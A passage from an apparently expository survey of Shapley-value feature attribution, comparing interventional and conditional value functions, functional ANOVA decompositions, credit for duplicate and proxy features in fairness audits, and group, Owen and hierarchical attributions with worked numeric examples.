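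which is the feature's own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate this with $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ and independent features with mean zero. When all three features equal 1, every term equals 1. Feature 1 then gets its own effect, half of the two-way interaction and a third of the three-way one, about 1.83 in total. Feature 3 takes part in only one interaction and gets 1.33.

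### Correlation as an interaction

Applied to the linear model $2x_1 + 3x_2$, with a correlation of 0.8 and the input $(1,1)$, the formulas give the following.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| effect of feature 1 | 2 | 4.4 |
| effect of feature 2 | 3 | 4.6 |
| interaction | 0 | −4.0 |
| attribution of feature 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| attribution of feature 2 | 3 | 2.6 |

The conditional effects add up to 9, although the prediction is 5, because each feature also gets credit for what its value implies about the other. The interaction of −4 corrects this double counting, and Shapley values split the correction equally between the two features. For standardised Gaussian features the interaction is $-r(b_2x_1 + b_1x_2)$. The model's formula has no term that combines the two features, so this interaction comes entirely from the data.

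In the copied-coin example, the conditional effects are 1/2 for each coin and the interaction is −1/2. These three numbers are more informative than the attributions of 1/4 each because they show that either coin alone is enough to know the output and that the second adds nothing.

The two value functions can also differ when their Shapley values are the same. In the earlier model $x_1x_2$, where half the population has $(0,0)$ and half has $(1,1)$, both functions give each feature a Shapley value of 0.25 at $(1,1)$. Under the interventional function, neither feature has an effect of its own and the interaction is 0.5, whereas under the conditional function each feature has an effect of 0.5 and the interaction is −0.5.

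Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, call these two kinds of interaction synergy and redundancy, and prove that conditional Shapley values cannot distinguish them. They classify an interaction as synergy if its covariance with the prediction is positive and as redundancy if it is negative. In the linear example the covariance is −17.9, which indicates redundancy. If the correlation is −0.8 instead, the covariance is +1.3 and the interaction counts as synergy, although the model is still a plain sum. The features then usually offset each other, so one alone gives little information about the prediction, while both together determine it. The sign therefore describes how the features' information combines, not whether the features interact in the model.

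Enouen and Liu also suggest a practical check, which is to train a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, on the same data. If it predicts as well as the original model, they consider SHAP explanations generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it does much worse, as in their experiment on classifying birds, the attributions probably hide important interactions. But passing the check is not enough to establish that conditional attributions are trustworthy. The linear example would pass perfectly and still has an interaction of −4, and Enouen and Liu prove that additive models can have conditional interactions when features are correlated.

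### Choosing a distribution and a treatment of interactions

Fumagalli and colleagues classify explanation methods by the distribution that supplies the values of absent features and by how much of each interaction a feature receives. The distributions they consider are a single baseline and those used by the interventional and conditional value functions. The three resulting decompositions agree if the features are independent, the baseline is the mean and the model is linear in each feature separately, which allows products such as $x_1x_2$ but not squares.

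For the interactions, a method can leave them out, share them or count them in full. Fumagalli and colleagues call the results pure, partial and full effects. The linear example gives these values for the two features:

| | Interactions counted | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| pure effect | none | 2 and 3 | 4.4 and 4.6 |
| partial effect (Shapley value) | equal shares | 2 and 3 | 2.4 and 2.6 |
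| full effect | all, in full | 2 and 3 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

Full effects, like permutation importance, measure what a feature adds once all the others are known. Under the conditional function, a feature the model does not use therefore has a full effect of zero, but its pure effect may not be zero. Whether an explanation credits unused features depends on how it treats interactions as well as on the distribution.

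An experiment by Fumagalli and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. They used four equally correlated, standardised Gaussian features and the function $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, which does not depend on the fourth. They fitted a model of the correct form and explained its prediction when every feature equals 1. At a correlation of 0.9, all four features had similarly large pure effects under the conditional function, while the full effects were small. For the true function, the exact pure effects are 6.5 for each of the first three features and 6.4 for the fourth, although the prediction exceeds its average by only 7.1. The full effects are all below 0.15.

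The treatment of interactions can change a feature's attribution even when the distribution stays the same. Fumagalli and colleagues also explained how a language model rated the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive Shapley value. It had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable", which fits its role of turning a negative opening into a positive review.

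### A value function for every decomposition

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that every way of writing the model as a sum of terms also determines exactly one value function, provided that $v(S)$ depends only on the values of the features in $S$ and equals the prediction when $S$ contains every feature. To construct it, we define $v(S)$ as the total of the terms that involve only features in $S$. Applying inclusion–exclusion to $v$ then recovers the original terms.

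This correspondence holds even for absurd decompositions. We could write $2x_1 + 3x_2$ as $(2x_1 + 7) + (3x_2 - 7)$, which gives attributions of 9 and −4 at $(1,1)$. These add up to the prediction and satisfy all of Shapley's conditions for the game this decomposition defines, so a preference for one value function has to come from some further requirement.

Bordt and von Luxburg offer one such requirement, which is that an explanation of an additive model should return the model's own curves. If $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, the interventional attribution of feature $i$ is

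$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)],$$

however strongly the features are correlated. The conditional function guarantees this only for independent features. They trained an additive model on US census data about travel and found that the Kernel SHAP values for one feature lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned.

They present this as a statistical reason to use the interventional function that needs no causal argument. It is a good reason for someone who wants to recover the model's formula. But the programs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ are all additive and make the same predictions when the two coins always match. The interventional function returns each program's own terms, so it gives three different explanations for the same predictions, and Frye and colleagues object to this.

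Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, derive the interventional value function from a different requirement. For any set of features, the terms that involve at least one of them must sum to zero when averaged over the set's joint distribution, without conditioning on the other features. They prove that exactly one decomposition meets this condition for every set, and that its Shapley values are the interventional ones. In this decomposition, a feature's partial dependence plot is its single-feature term plus the constant.

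The condition lets us remove a protected feature, such as sex, from a model by deleting every term that involves it. This gives the same result as averaging the model's output over the feature's marginal distribution. In the linear example, removing feature 1 leaves $3x_2$. Averaging over its conditional distribution would leave $4.6x_2$, because feature 2 would then act as a proxy for feature 1. Hiabu and colleagues justify using the marginal distribution by assuming that the protected feature affects the other features and the outcome, and that nothing else confounds these relationships.

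Hiabu and colleagues also show that a Shapley value can be zero when its components are not. Let $f = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, with standardised features and a correlation of 0.3. At $(1, -0.7)$, feature 1 has an effect of 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its interventional attribution is zero. Feature 2 gets the whole difference of −1.7 between the prediction and the average. They suggest measuring overall importance by adding up the absolute sizes of the components, which avoids this cancellation and would give feature 1 a contribution of 0.8 here.

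The effects themselves still depend on the correlation. The effect of feature 1 in this model is $x_1 - 2r$, so it is −0.6 for someone with an average value of $x_1$. This is because the average prediction includes the average of $2x_1x_2$, which is 0.6, and fixing $x_1$ while drawing $x_2$ separately removes that 0.6.

Hiabu and colleagues conclude that when features are correlated, an explanation of a single prediction must list all the interactions to be meaningful. This is too strong for additive models, where the interventional attributions already give the complete formula. Listing every interaction is also hard in general, because a decomposition over $M$ features has up to $2^M$ terms. It is manageable for models built from small pieces. If one decision tree uses two features and another uses three others, decomposing each tree separately requires 10 averages in total, compared with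 31 for all five features together.

Estimating the interactions also takes more data than one might expect from estimating Shapley values. Bordt and von Luxburg decomposed a classifier that predicts from the most similar past cases. When they used 500 records per coalition, they found some interactions among four or five features that disappeared when they used 5,000.

### Splitting a conditional attribution into two parts

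Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, propose giving both kinds of explanation at once. They describe two settings with the same model, $f = x_1$, and the same correlated features. In a court, $x_1$ is a record of past offences and $x_2$ is race, and the defendant wants to know whether the model uses race. In a hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate and $x_2$ is obesity. They argue that the patient's explanation should give obesity some credit, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and therefore the predicted risk.

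Michiels and colleagues split each step of the conditional calculation in two. When feature $i$ becomes known, they first put its value into the model without updating the absent features, and call the resulting change the model part. They then update the absent features in light of the new value, and the further change is the dependence part. Heskes and colleagues had divided causal Shapley values into direct and indirect effects in the same way, but Michiels and colleagues use ordinary conditional distributions, so they don't need a causal graph.

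In the linear example, feature 1 contributes 4.4 when it comes first, of which 2 is the model part and 2.4 is what it reveals about feature 2. When it comes second it contributes 0.4, all of it in the model part, because nothing remains to update. Averaging over both orders gives these results:

| | Model part | Dependence part | Conditional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
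| feature 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

A feature the model does not use always has a model part of zero, which answers the defendant's question. But the model parts of 1.2 and 1.8 are smaller than the interventional attributions of 2 and 3. When feature 2 is already known, most of feature 1's contribution can be predicted from it, and the model part counts only the remainder. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that neither part is a Shapley value by itself, since neither adds up to the full difference between the prediction and the average.

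The dependence part is also weaker evidence for the patient than the hospital example implies, because it would be the same whether obesity raised the heart rate or a third condition caused both. Losing weight would help only in the first case. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive but note that they are often unknown.

### A decomposition designed for dependent features

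In 1994, Charles Stone developed another way to extend functional ANOVA to dependent features, which Giles Hooker took further in 2007. This generalised functional ANOVA requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group of its features. An interaction between age and income, for example, must contain nothing that age alone or income alone could predict.

The linear model $2x_1 + 3x_2$ already satisfies this requirement, with effects of 2 and 3 at $(1,1)$ and no interaction. The result uses the real distribution of the features and still agrees with the interventional function. If the model contains a product, however, the requirement leads to a third answer. For $f = x_1x_2$ with standardised Gaussian features, the effect of feature $i$ is $\frac{r}{1+r^2}(x_i^2 - 1)$. At $x = (2,1)$ and $r = 0.8$, sharing the interaction equally gives these attributions:

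| Decomposition | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| interventional | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| generalised functional ANOVA | 1.33 | −0.13 |
| conditional | 1.80 | −0.60 |

Until recently, there was no explicit formula for the generalised terms with dependent features in general. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, provide one for continuous features that lie within fixed limits. They build the terms for a set $S$ from functions proportional to

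$$\frac{\prod_{j \in S} P_{m_j}(x_j)}{p_S(x_S)},$$

where $p_S$ is the density of the features in $S$ and each $P_m$ is a Legendre polynomial, a standard curve whose integral over the feature's range is zero. To find the covariance with a function of fewer features, we multiply by that function and by the density, and integrate. The density cancels, and the integral over any feature missing from the smaller group is zero. The requirement therefore holds automatically, and estimating the decomposition becomes a regression of the model's predictions on these functions.

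Ferrere and colleagues tested a simple version of the method on six datasets, using only single-feature effects and, in some cases, interactions between pairs. It accounted for 85 to 100 per cent of the variance in the models' predictions. They do not yet have a theory of how accurate the estimated terms are, and the method has to estimate the features' densities.

When the decomposition is unique, a feature the model does not use gets zero, because the decomposition without that feature already meets the requirement. The terms also depend only on inputs that can occur. This seems to satisfy both sides of the dispute, but the proof assumes that the density is nowhere zero within the limits, so every combination of values there must be possible. Age and years in work violate this assumption, because a 20-year-old cannot have worked for 30 years.

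*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) does allow impossible combinations when features take a limited number of values. The decomposition may then not be unique, and the paper recommends choosing one with simple, low-order terms. This preference does not help with the copied coin, because giving all the credit to the first coin is as simple as giving it all to the second, and both meet the requirement.

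If the impossible combinations are made merely rare, the decomposition is unique, but the attributions again depend on how the program treats inputs that almost never occur. For example, if the second coin differs from the first once in a million tosses, the program $10x_1 - 9x_2$ has a unique decomposition, and its attributions when both coins show 1 are the interventional values, 5 and −4.5.

### Why a choice remains

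Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, extend the correspondence beyond Shapley values. They show that a wide range of methods that work by removing features can be described by the model behaviour they explain, the decomposition they use and the weights they give its terms. They also prove that every additive decomposition corresponds to some way of removing features. In terms of functional ANOVA, the dispute over value functions is therefore about which decomposition to use, and choosing between the interventional and conditional functions means choosing a distribution. Herren and colleagues likewise treat the choice of distribution as a technical decision for the user of SHAP.

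The copied coin shows why a better decomposition could not remove this choice. Suppose we want unused features to get zero, programs with the same predictions on all possible inputs to get the same attributions, and the attributions to add up to the usual total. The program $x_1$ doesn't use the second coin and the program $x_2$ doesn't use the first, so each program's unused coin must get zero. Since the two programs always make the same predictions, they must have the same attributions, which means both coins get zero in both programs. But when both coins show 1, the attributions have to add up to 1/2. The interventional function avoids this contradiction by giving the two programs different attributions, and the conditional function avoids it by giving credit to an unused coin.

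## How credit is divided among proxies and duplicate features

The copied coin example has only one duplicate, but real datasets often record the same information many times, for example as age and date of birth, or as several measures of the same debt. The number of duplicates affects conditional attributions even when the model ignores the duplicates, but it affects interventional attributions only if the model uses them.

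### Exact copies

Suppose a model reads only $x_1$, and the list of features to explain also includes $k$ copies of $x_1$ that the model ignores. As with the copied coin, the conditional function gives all the credit to whichever of these $k+1$ features arrives first, so each attribution is

$$\phi_j = \frac{f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{k+1}.$$

If $x_1$ has an attribution of 0.06 on its own, the conditional value function gives it 0.03 when the feature list includes one copy of it and 0.006 when the list includes nine. The interventional value function gives $x_1$ 0.06 in every case.

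Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove this result and show that any feature that determines $x_1$ and is determined by it has the same effect as an identical copy. They study malware detection, where a single trick for disguising a program can change many measurements of the file at once. The feature a detector relies on most could then look minor because many other columns in the dataset contain the same information.

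Copies can also change the credit of other features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* derives the general formulas for two features when one of them is listed once or twice. In the linear model $2x_1 + 3x_2$, with a correlation of 0.8 and the input $(1,1)$, feature 1 adds 4.4 if it comes before feature 2 and 0.4 if it comes after. A copy of feature 2 makes feature 1 less likely to come first, which lowers feature 1's credit.

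| Copies of feature 2 on the list | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Each copy | Feature 2 and its copies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.40 | 2.60 | – | 2.60 |
| one | 1.73 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 3.27 |
| nine | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 4.24 |

Feature 2 has the larger attribution in the first row but the smaller one in the others, although the model and the prediction are the same in every row. The interventional attributions are always 2 and 3, and the copies get zero.

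This matters for fairness audits. Suppose one of two identical features is sensitive and the other isn't. The same paper points out that an auditor who lists both will get different numbers from one who lists only one. It discusses a remedy that uses only feature orderings in which causes come before their effects, so a copy that is an effect of the original gets zero. This requires knowing which feature is the cause. Another remedy is to treat the copies as a single group.

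### When the model uses the copies

Training may spread a model's weight over several copies of a feature, and interventional credit then follows the fitted weights. As with the different programs for the copied coin, the data cannot determine these weights, which therefore depend on the training method. A lasso penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients tends to keep one copy and drop the others, while a penalty on their squares divides the weight equally.

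Mohseni and colleagues tested how duplicate features affect attributions in boosted trees trained on EMBER-2018, a public dataset of Windows program files. When they duplicated 20 features, the originals' total attribution fell from 4.08 to 2.06 and the copies received 2.26. They then added up to 100 duplicates to each group of features. The originals lost on average 45 per cent of their credit with LightGBM and 38 per cent with XGBoost, two popular programs for training boosted trees. With XGBoost, some groups lost more than 80 per cent and others gained credit. The detectors' accuracy did not change.

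Mohseni and colleagues present this as confirmation of their formula, but the formula applies to copies that the model ignores. They attribute the results to how each program chooses among identical columns when building a tree, which implies that the trees used some of the copies. Interventional attributions would then change too. If ignored copies had diluted the credit, the originals should also have kept losing credit as more copies of the same feature were added, but with LightGBM the loss levelled off at 40 to 50 per cent.

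Chance can decide which feature gets the credit even when the features are strongly correlated but not identical. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 20 XGBoost models for each of several settings, changing only the random seed within a setting. They ranked two features with a correlation of 0.9 by their average absolute SHAP value.

| True coefficients | How often two models ranked the features differently |
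|---|---|
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 50.5% |
| 1.05 and 0.95 | 33.7% |
| 1.10 and 0.90 | 0% |

These figures come from the interventional version of TreeSHAP. Caraker and colleagues attribute the instability to boosting, in which each new tree fits the errors that earlier trees left. The feature that the first tree happens to choose therefore absorbs much of the information the two features share. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the credit evens out as the number of trees grows.

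In a lending example from Caraker and colleagues, income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated and about equally useful. A rejected applicant might be told that their income was too low or that their debts were too high, depending on the random seed used in training. Caraker and colleagues conclude that using SHAP to check a single model for proxy discrimination can amount to a coin flip. This is true if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about the training procedure, or if the lender will retrain the model. It is less of a problem for an auditor examining the one model a lender uses, because the seed did determine how that model works.

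They also prove that rankings can still flip under the conditional function when two features have equal effects. However, a flip may involve only a small amount of credit. In a linear model with two standardised Gaussian features and the input $(1,1)$, the two conditional attributions differ by $(1-r)(b_1-b_2)$. At a correlation of 0.9, this is a tenth of the interventional difference.

### Credit for a feature outside the model

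A feature that is only partly informative about a used one also gets conditional credit. If the model returns $g(x_1)$ and ignores $x_2$, the attribution of $x_2$ is

$$\phi_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}[g(X_1) \mid x_2] - \mathbb{E}[g(X_1)]\right).$$

This is half the change in the expected prediction when we learn $x_2$, because $x_2$ contributes nothing when it is added after $x_1$. Body mass index similarly received credit in the mortality model of Chen and colleagues, because it carries information about features the model does use, such as waist circumference.

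The sign of this credit depends on the population. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and an applicant is self-employed. Being self-employed gets credit for lowering the applicant's risk in a region where self-employed people earn more than average, and for raising it where they earn less. Mohseni and colleagues regard such reversals as a failure of the conditional function. They are a failure if the attribution is supposed to describe the model, which is the same in both regions, but they correctly describe how self-employment relates to income in each region.

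### The dispute over indirect influence

Lenders often leave protected attributes such as race or sex out of their models. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) explains that this isn't enough, because postcodes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information. It also distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features linked to the protected attribute, from complex proxies, which are sets of features jointly linked to it. An auditor who knows applicants' protected attributes can add them to the list of features to explain. The conditional function may then give an excluded attribute credit through its proxies, while the interventional function always gives it zero.

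*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes an "indirect influence" debate over whether an excluded attribute should receive credit. On one side, it cites 2018 work by Adler and colleagues, who measure a feature's information by how well the other features predict it. This approach can expose redlining, which is refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods to exclude people by race. A lender can redline without recording anyone's race, so an audit of only the recorded inputs could miss the discrimination.

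Merrick and Taly, by contrast, find it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot change the output. One could also rewrite the model as a function that doesn't take this feature as an input, which makes it hard to say the feature influenced the calculation. The paper describes the choice as a catch-22 because both value functions introduce serious problems.

The conditional function has an advantage when the proxy is complex. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair coins, and suppose people belong to a protected group exactly when the two differ. If a model returns 1 when the coins differ and 0 otherwise, its output matches group membership exactly. Neither coin is correlated with the group, so checking the features one at a time would not reveal the problem. For a member of the group, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2. If group membership is included among the features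 being explained, the conditional function gives it 1/3 and each coin 1/12, while the interventional function gives it 0 and each coin 1/4. However, an auditor could find the same problem without Shapley values by comparing the model's average output for the two groups.

### Proxies and legitimate causes

Conditional credit for a protected attribute does not show whether the model is using a harmful proxy or a legitimate cause that is more common in one group. For example, two lenders could each use a model with one yes-or-no feature. Lender A's feature is whether the applicant has missed payments, and Lender B's is which of two areas the applicant lives in. Both models give a 35 per cent risk of default if the feature is 1 and 15 per cent if it is 0. Half of each lender's applicants are in group 1, and the feature equals 1 for 75 per cent of group 1 and 25 per cent of group 0. The lenders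 differ only in who actually defaults.

| Group | Feature | Default rate, Lender A | Default rate, Lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15% | 5% |
| 0 | 1 | 35% | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 45% |

Each model gives the correct average risk for people with the same value of its feature. But missed payments predict default within each group, whereas the area predicts default only because it is correlated with the applicant's group.

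For an applicant in group 1 whose feature is 1, the prediction is 0.10 above average. The interventional function gives all of this to the feature and none to the group, so a zero for the group does not show that Lender B avoids proxies. The retrained census network, which no longer responded to sex but made nearly the same decisions, is a larger example. The conditional function gives 0.075 to the feature and 0.025 to the group. Each function gives the same numbers for both lenders, because both functions depend only on the model and the distribution of the features. Neither uses the default rates, which distinguish the two cases.

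An auditor therefore needs information from outside the model. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines a proxy relative to stated background knowledge about how the features are related, so nothing counts as a proxy for a protected attribute if that knowledge doesn't include the attribute. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test of whether a ranking still depends on a protected attribute after allowing for features that are relevant to the task. Someone has to decide which features are relevant before running the test. Lender A would pass if missed payments count as relevant, and Lender B would fail if the area doesn't.

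Causal analysis can separate some of the pathways through which a feature affects an outcome. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) uses US mortgage data to compare a causal analysis with SHAP values for a boosted-tree model that predicts which applications lenders deny. SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points to race, while the causal analysis estimated a direct effect of 1.9 points and an indirect effect of 6.1 points through features such as credit score and debt-to-income ratio. The paper criticizes SHAP for crediting these features without separating legitimate risk from structural inequality. Its 6.1-point estimate does not separate them either, because a credit score can reflect both.

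### Comparing the attributions of two groups

Even a conditional attribution of zero does not prove that the output is unrelated to a protected attribute. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model returns $x_1$, which is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the protected attribute is $x_1^2$. One group has scores of −1 and 1, and the other has −2 and 2. Both groups average zero, so learning someone's group does not change their expected score, and both value functions give the protected attribute zero credit for every person. But a lender that approves scores above 1.5 would approve half of the second group and nobody from the first.

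Mougan and colleagues conclude that an auditor should look at the attributions of all the other features. They define equal treatment as statistical independence between these attributions and the protected attribute. To test for it, they train a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict a person's group from the attributions. They evaluate it by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

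This is a stricter test than comparing predictions. The attributions add up to the prediction minus a constant, so if they are independent of the group, the prediction must be too. The reverse is not true, because differences in attributions can cancel out. For example, one group may gain from its income and lose from its savings while the other does the opposite. One test used census data and a model that predicts employment to compare people recorded as Black with those recorded as "Other". The AUC for distinguishing the two groups was 0.744 using the attributions and 0.524 using the predictions.

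They also used linear models for four census tasks and a linear inspector to check whether the choice of value function affects the result. The table gives the inspector's AUC for distinguishing people recorded as White from those recorded as "Other".

| Prediction task | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| income | 0.736438 | 0.736439 |
| employment | 0.747923 | 0.747923 |
| moving house | 0.690734 | 0.690735 |
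| travel time | 0.790512 | 0.790512 |

Mougan and colleagues call the differences negligible, but this test could hardly have revealed any. When the model is linear and the features are Gaussian, both kinds of attribution are linear functions of the features, so a linear inspector can usually make the same predictions from either, though normally with different coefficients. In the income task, however, the inspector's coefficients also matched to about four decimal places, apart from one sign that looks like a misprint. This suggests that the two sets of attributions were themselves almost identical, so the experiment is weak evidence about cases where they differ.

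The choice of value function can matter a great deal when the model ignores a feature. Suppose the model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, both features are standardised and Gaussian with a correlation of only 0.1, and the protected group consists of everyone with a positive $x_2$. The interventional attribution of $x_2$ is always zero, so the inspector can use only $x_1$ to predict the group, and its AUC is about 0.55. The conditional attribution of $x_2$ is $0.05x_2$, which is tiny but has the same sign as $x_2$, so the inspector can identify every person's group and its AUC is 1. Conditional attributions would therefore indicate the greatest possible difference in treatment, even though the model's predictions are almost unrelated to the group.

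## Attributions for groups, hierarchies and cohorts

The two value functions lead to different attributions for correlated features because one feature can be known while the other is absent. If the two features always become known together, the correlation between them no longer matters. Grouping related features can therefore reduce the difference, but someone has to choose the groups.

### Groups as players

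To compute group Shapley values, we apply Shapley's formula to groups of features instead of single features. A coalition is then a set of groups, and we calculate $v(S)$ as before, treating every feature in those groups as known. If the groups are independent, the interventional and conditional functions are equal for every coalition, so they give each group the same attribution. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos et al., 2021) proves this for any model, however strongly the features within a group depend on one another.

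In the copied-coin example, the two coins together get 1/2 under both functions. If we add an independent third feature to the linear model $2x_1 + 3x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, the first two features together get 5 under both functions at $(x_1, x_2) = (1,1)$. The functions differ only in whether they split the 5 into 2 and 3 or into 2.4 and 2.6.

Grouping also saves computation. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) calculate in *groupShapley* that putting 50 features into five groups reduces the number of terms in Shapley's formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

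### Grouping first or adding up afterwards

Adding up the attributions of a group's members can give a different result from treating the group as one player. Let $f = x_1x_2x_3$, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. Each feature gets 1/3, so features 1 and 2 add up to 2/3. If features 1 and 2 form one player, there are two players, both needed for a nonzero output, so each gets 1/2.

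Grouping can also remove a feature's credit. Suppose a fraud detector flags a transaction when at least two of three signals are on. With all three on and a baseline of all off, each signal gets 1/3. If the first two signals form a group, that group triggers the flag by itself and adding the third signal never changes the result, so the group gets 1 and the third signal gets 0, although the detector uses it.

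Jullum and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values for groups directly gives the same result as summing the members' Shapley values if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Independence alone is not enough. Miroshnikov and colleagues give the example $f = x_2x_3$, where $x_1$ is correlated with $x_2$ and $x_3$ is independent of both. With standardised Gaussian features, a correlation of 0.8 and all values equal to 1, the group of features 1 and 2 gets 0.5 under both value functions. Summing the members' attributions gives 0.5 under the interventional function but 0.37 under the conditional one. Grouping first can therefore remove a disagreement between the value functions that summing afterwards would preserve.

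In simulations with ten Gaussian features, Jullum and colleagues found that the two methods generally differed more as the correlation between groups increased. They also report a large difference for a nonlinear model with independent features and interactions between pairs of features in different groups. Both methods should divide such an interaction equally between the two groups. Their exact attributions would then be the same, so the difference probably comes from the computation.

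### Choosing the groups

Aas and colleagues formed the 12 feature groups in their mortgage model by clustering on Kendall's tau, which is the share of customer pairs that two features rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The conditional method and Kernel SHAP still gave opposite signs to one group's contribution to a customer's risk. This can happen if the groups remain dependent or if the model combines features from different groups.

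Rank and linear correlations can miss relationships that rise and then fall. Miroshnikov and colleagues instead use the maximal information coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only if two features are independent. They simulated seven features, including one feature and noisy versions of its square, its sine and half its value. Clustering by linear correlation grouped the original feature only with the half-value version, while clustering by the maximal information coefficient grouped all four.

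Both measures compare only two features at a time, so they can miss joint dependence. In the earlier example, each person has two fair coins and belongs to the protected group exactly when the coins differ. Every pair of these three features is independent, so a pairwise method would put each feature in its own group, even though any two determine the third.

One can also group features by meaning. Jullum and colleagues did this for a random forest that predicted car insurance claims from 10,302 records, with groups for personal information, track record and the car. For a 37-year-old father with a revoked licence and ten penalty points, track record greatly increased the predicted probability of a claim. This explanation is easy to understand, but "personal information" includes features as different as income and distance to work, and opposite effects within the group can cancel out. Groups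 based on meaning may also depend on each other, since people with higher incomes probably own more valuable cars.

The researchers say there is no gold standard for grouping features and suggest comparing several groupings. Larger groups are more likely to be independent of each other but give less detail. If all the features form one group, the two value functions always agree, but the explanation contains only the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

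### When groups remain dependent

In the earlier model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, all three features have correlations of 0.8 with each other. If we group features 1 and 2 but leave out feature 3, the attributions at $(1,1,1)$ are as follows.

| Method | Features 1 and 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| interventional, by either method | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| conditional, grouped first | 3.13 | 2.87 |
| conditional, added up afterwards | 3.84 | 2.16 |

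Grouping the features first makes the interventional and conditional attributions similar in this example, but not at every input. At $(1,1,-1)$, the interventional group attributions are 3 and −3, while the conditional ones are 5.53 and −5.53. The conditional attributions are larger because the first two features create a strong expectation that the third will be high, but it is low.

### The Owen value

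A group's attribution does not show which of its members mattered. In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a value that divides credit among groups and then among their members. It averages a feature's contributions over only those orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another, without interruption by another group. For feature $i$ in a group $B$ with $b$ members, the formula is

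$$\phi_i = \sum_{R}\sum_{T \subseteq B \setminus \{i\}} \frac{r!\,(G-r-1)!}{G!}\,\frac{t!\,(b-t-1)!}{b!}\left[v(Q \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q \cup T)\right],$$

where $G$ is the number of groups, $R$ runs over sets of $r$ other groups, $Q$ contains all the features in those groups, and $T$ contains $t$ other members of $B$.

For $f = x_1x_2x_3$ with features 1 and 2 grouped, the allowed orders are 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. The last feature to arrive gets all the credit, so the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The values for features 1 and 2 add up to 1/2, the Shapley value of their group as a single player. This always holds because, as *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains, a feature's Owen value is its contribution to its group's Shapley value. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends Owen values for fraud detection when several signals provide the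 same kind of evidence, because each signal still gets credit.

The Owen value also prevents duplicate features from reducing the attributions of other groups. In the model $2x_1 + 3x_2$, listing nine copies of feature 2 lowered feature 1's conditional attribution from 2.40 to 0.76. If feature 2 and its copies form a group, feature 1's attribution stays at 2.40 and the ten identical features get 0.26 each.

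We still have to choose a value function to divide credit within a group. Under the interventional function, an unused feature has an Owen value of zero, but under the conditional function it may not. Some other two-level methods can give an unused feature credit even under the interventional function. The two-step Shapley value, which Miroshnikov and colleagues consider because it takes less computation, finds each member's Shapley value within its own group and divides the group's remaining credit equally. For $f = x_1x_3$ with features 1 and 2 grouped, all feature values equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, it gives the unused feature 2 an attribution of 1/4.

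The choice of method can affect how much weight a group of features receives. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) reports that, for one borrower in a credit dataset, Owen values gave one group much more weight than Baseline Shapley or Integrated Gradients did.

### Hierarchies of groups

Groups can contain smaller groups, forming a tree. The method divides credit between the largest groups first, then works down to the individual features. *ShapBPT* (2026) credits the Partition Explainer in the SHAP software with pioneering this approach for images, where the features are pixels and the groups are regions.

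The calculation is much smaller if every group in the tree splits in two. At each level, the half without a given pixel arrives either entirely before or entirely after the half that contains it. With $d$ levels, the pixel's attribution is therefore an average of $2^d$ steps. A balanced tree over 1,024 pixels has ten levels, so each pixel needs 1,024 steps, compared with $2^{1023}$ terms in the ordinary formula.

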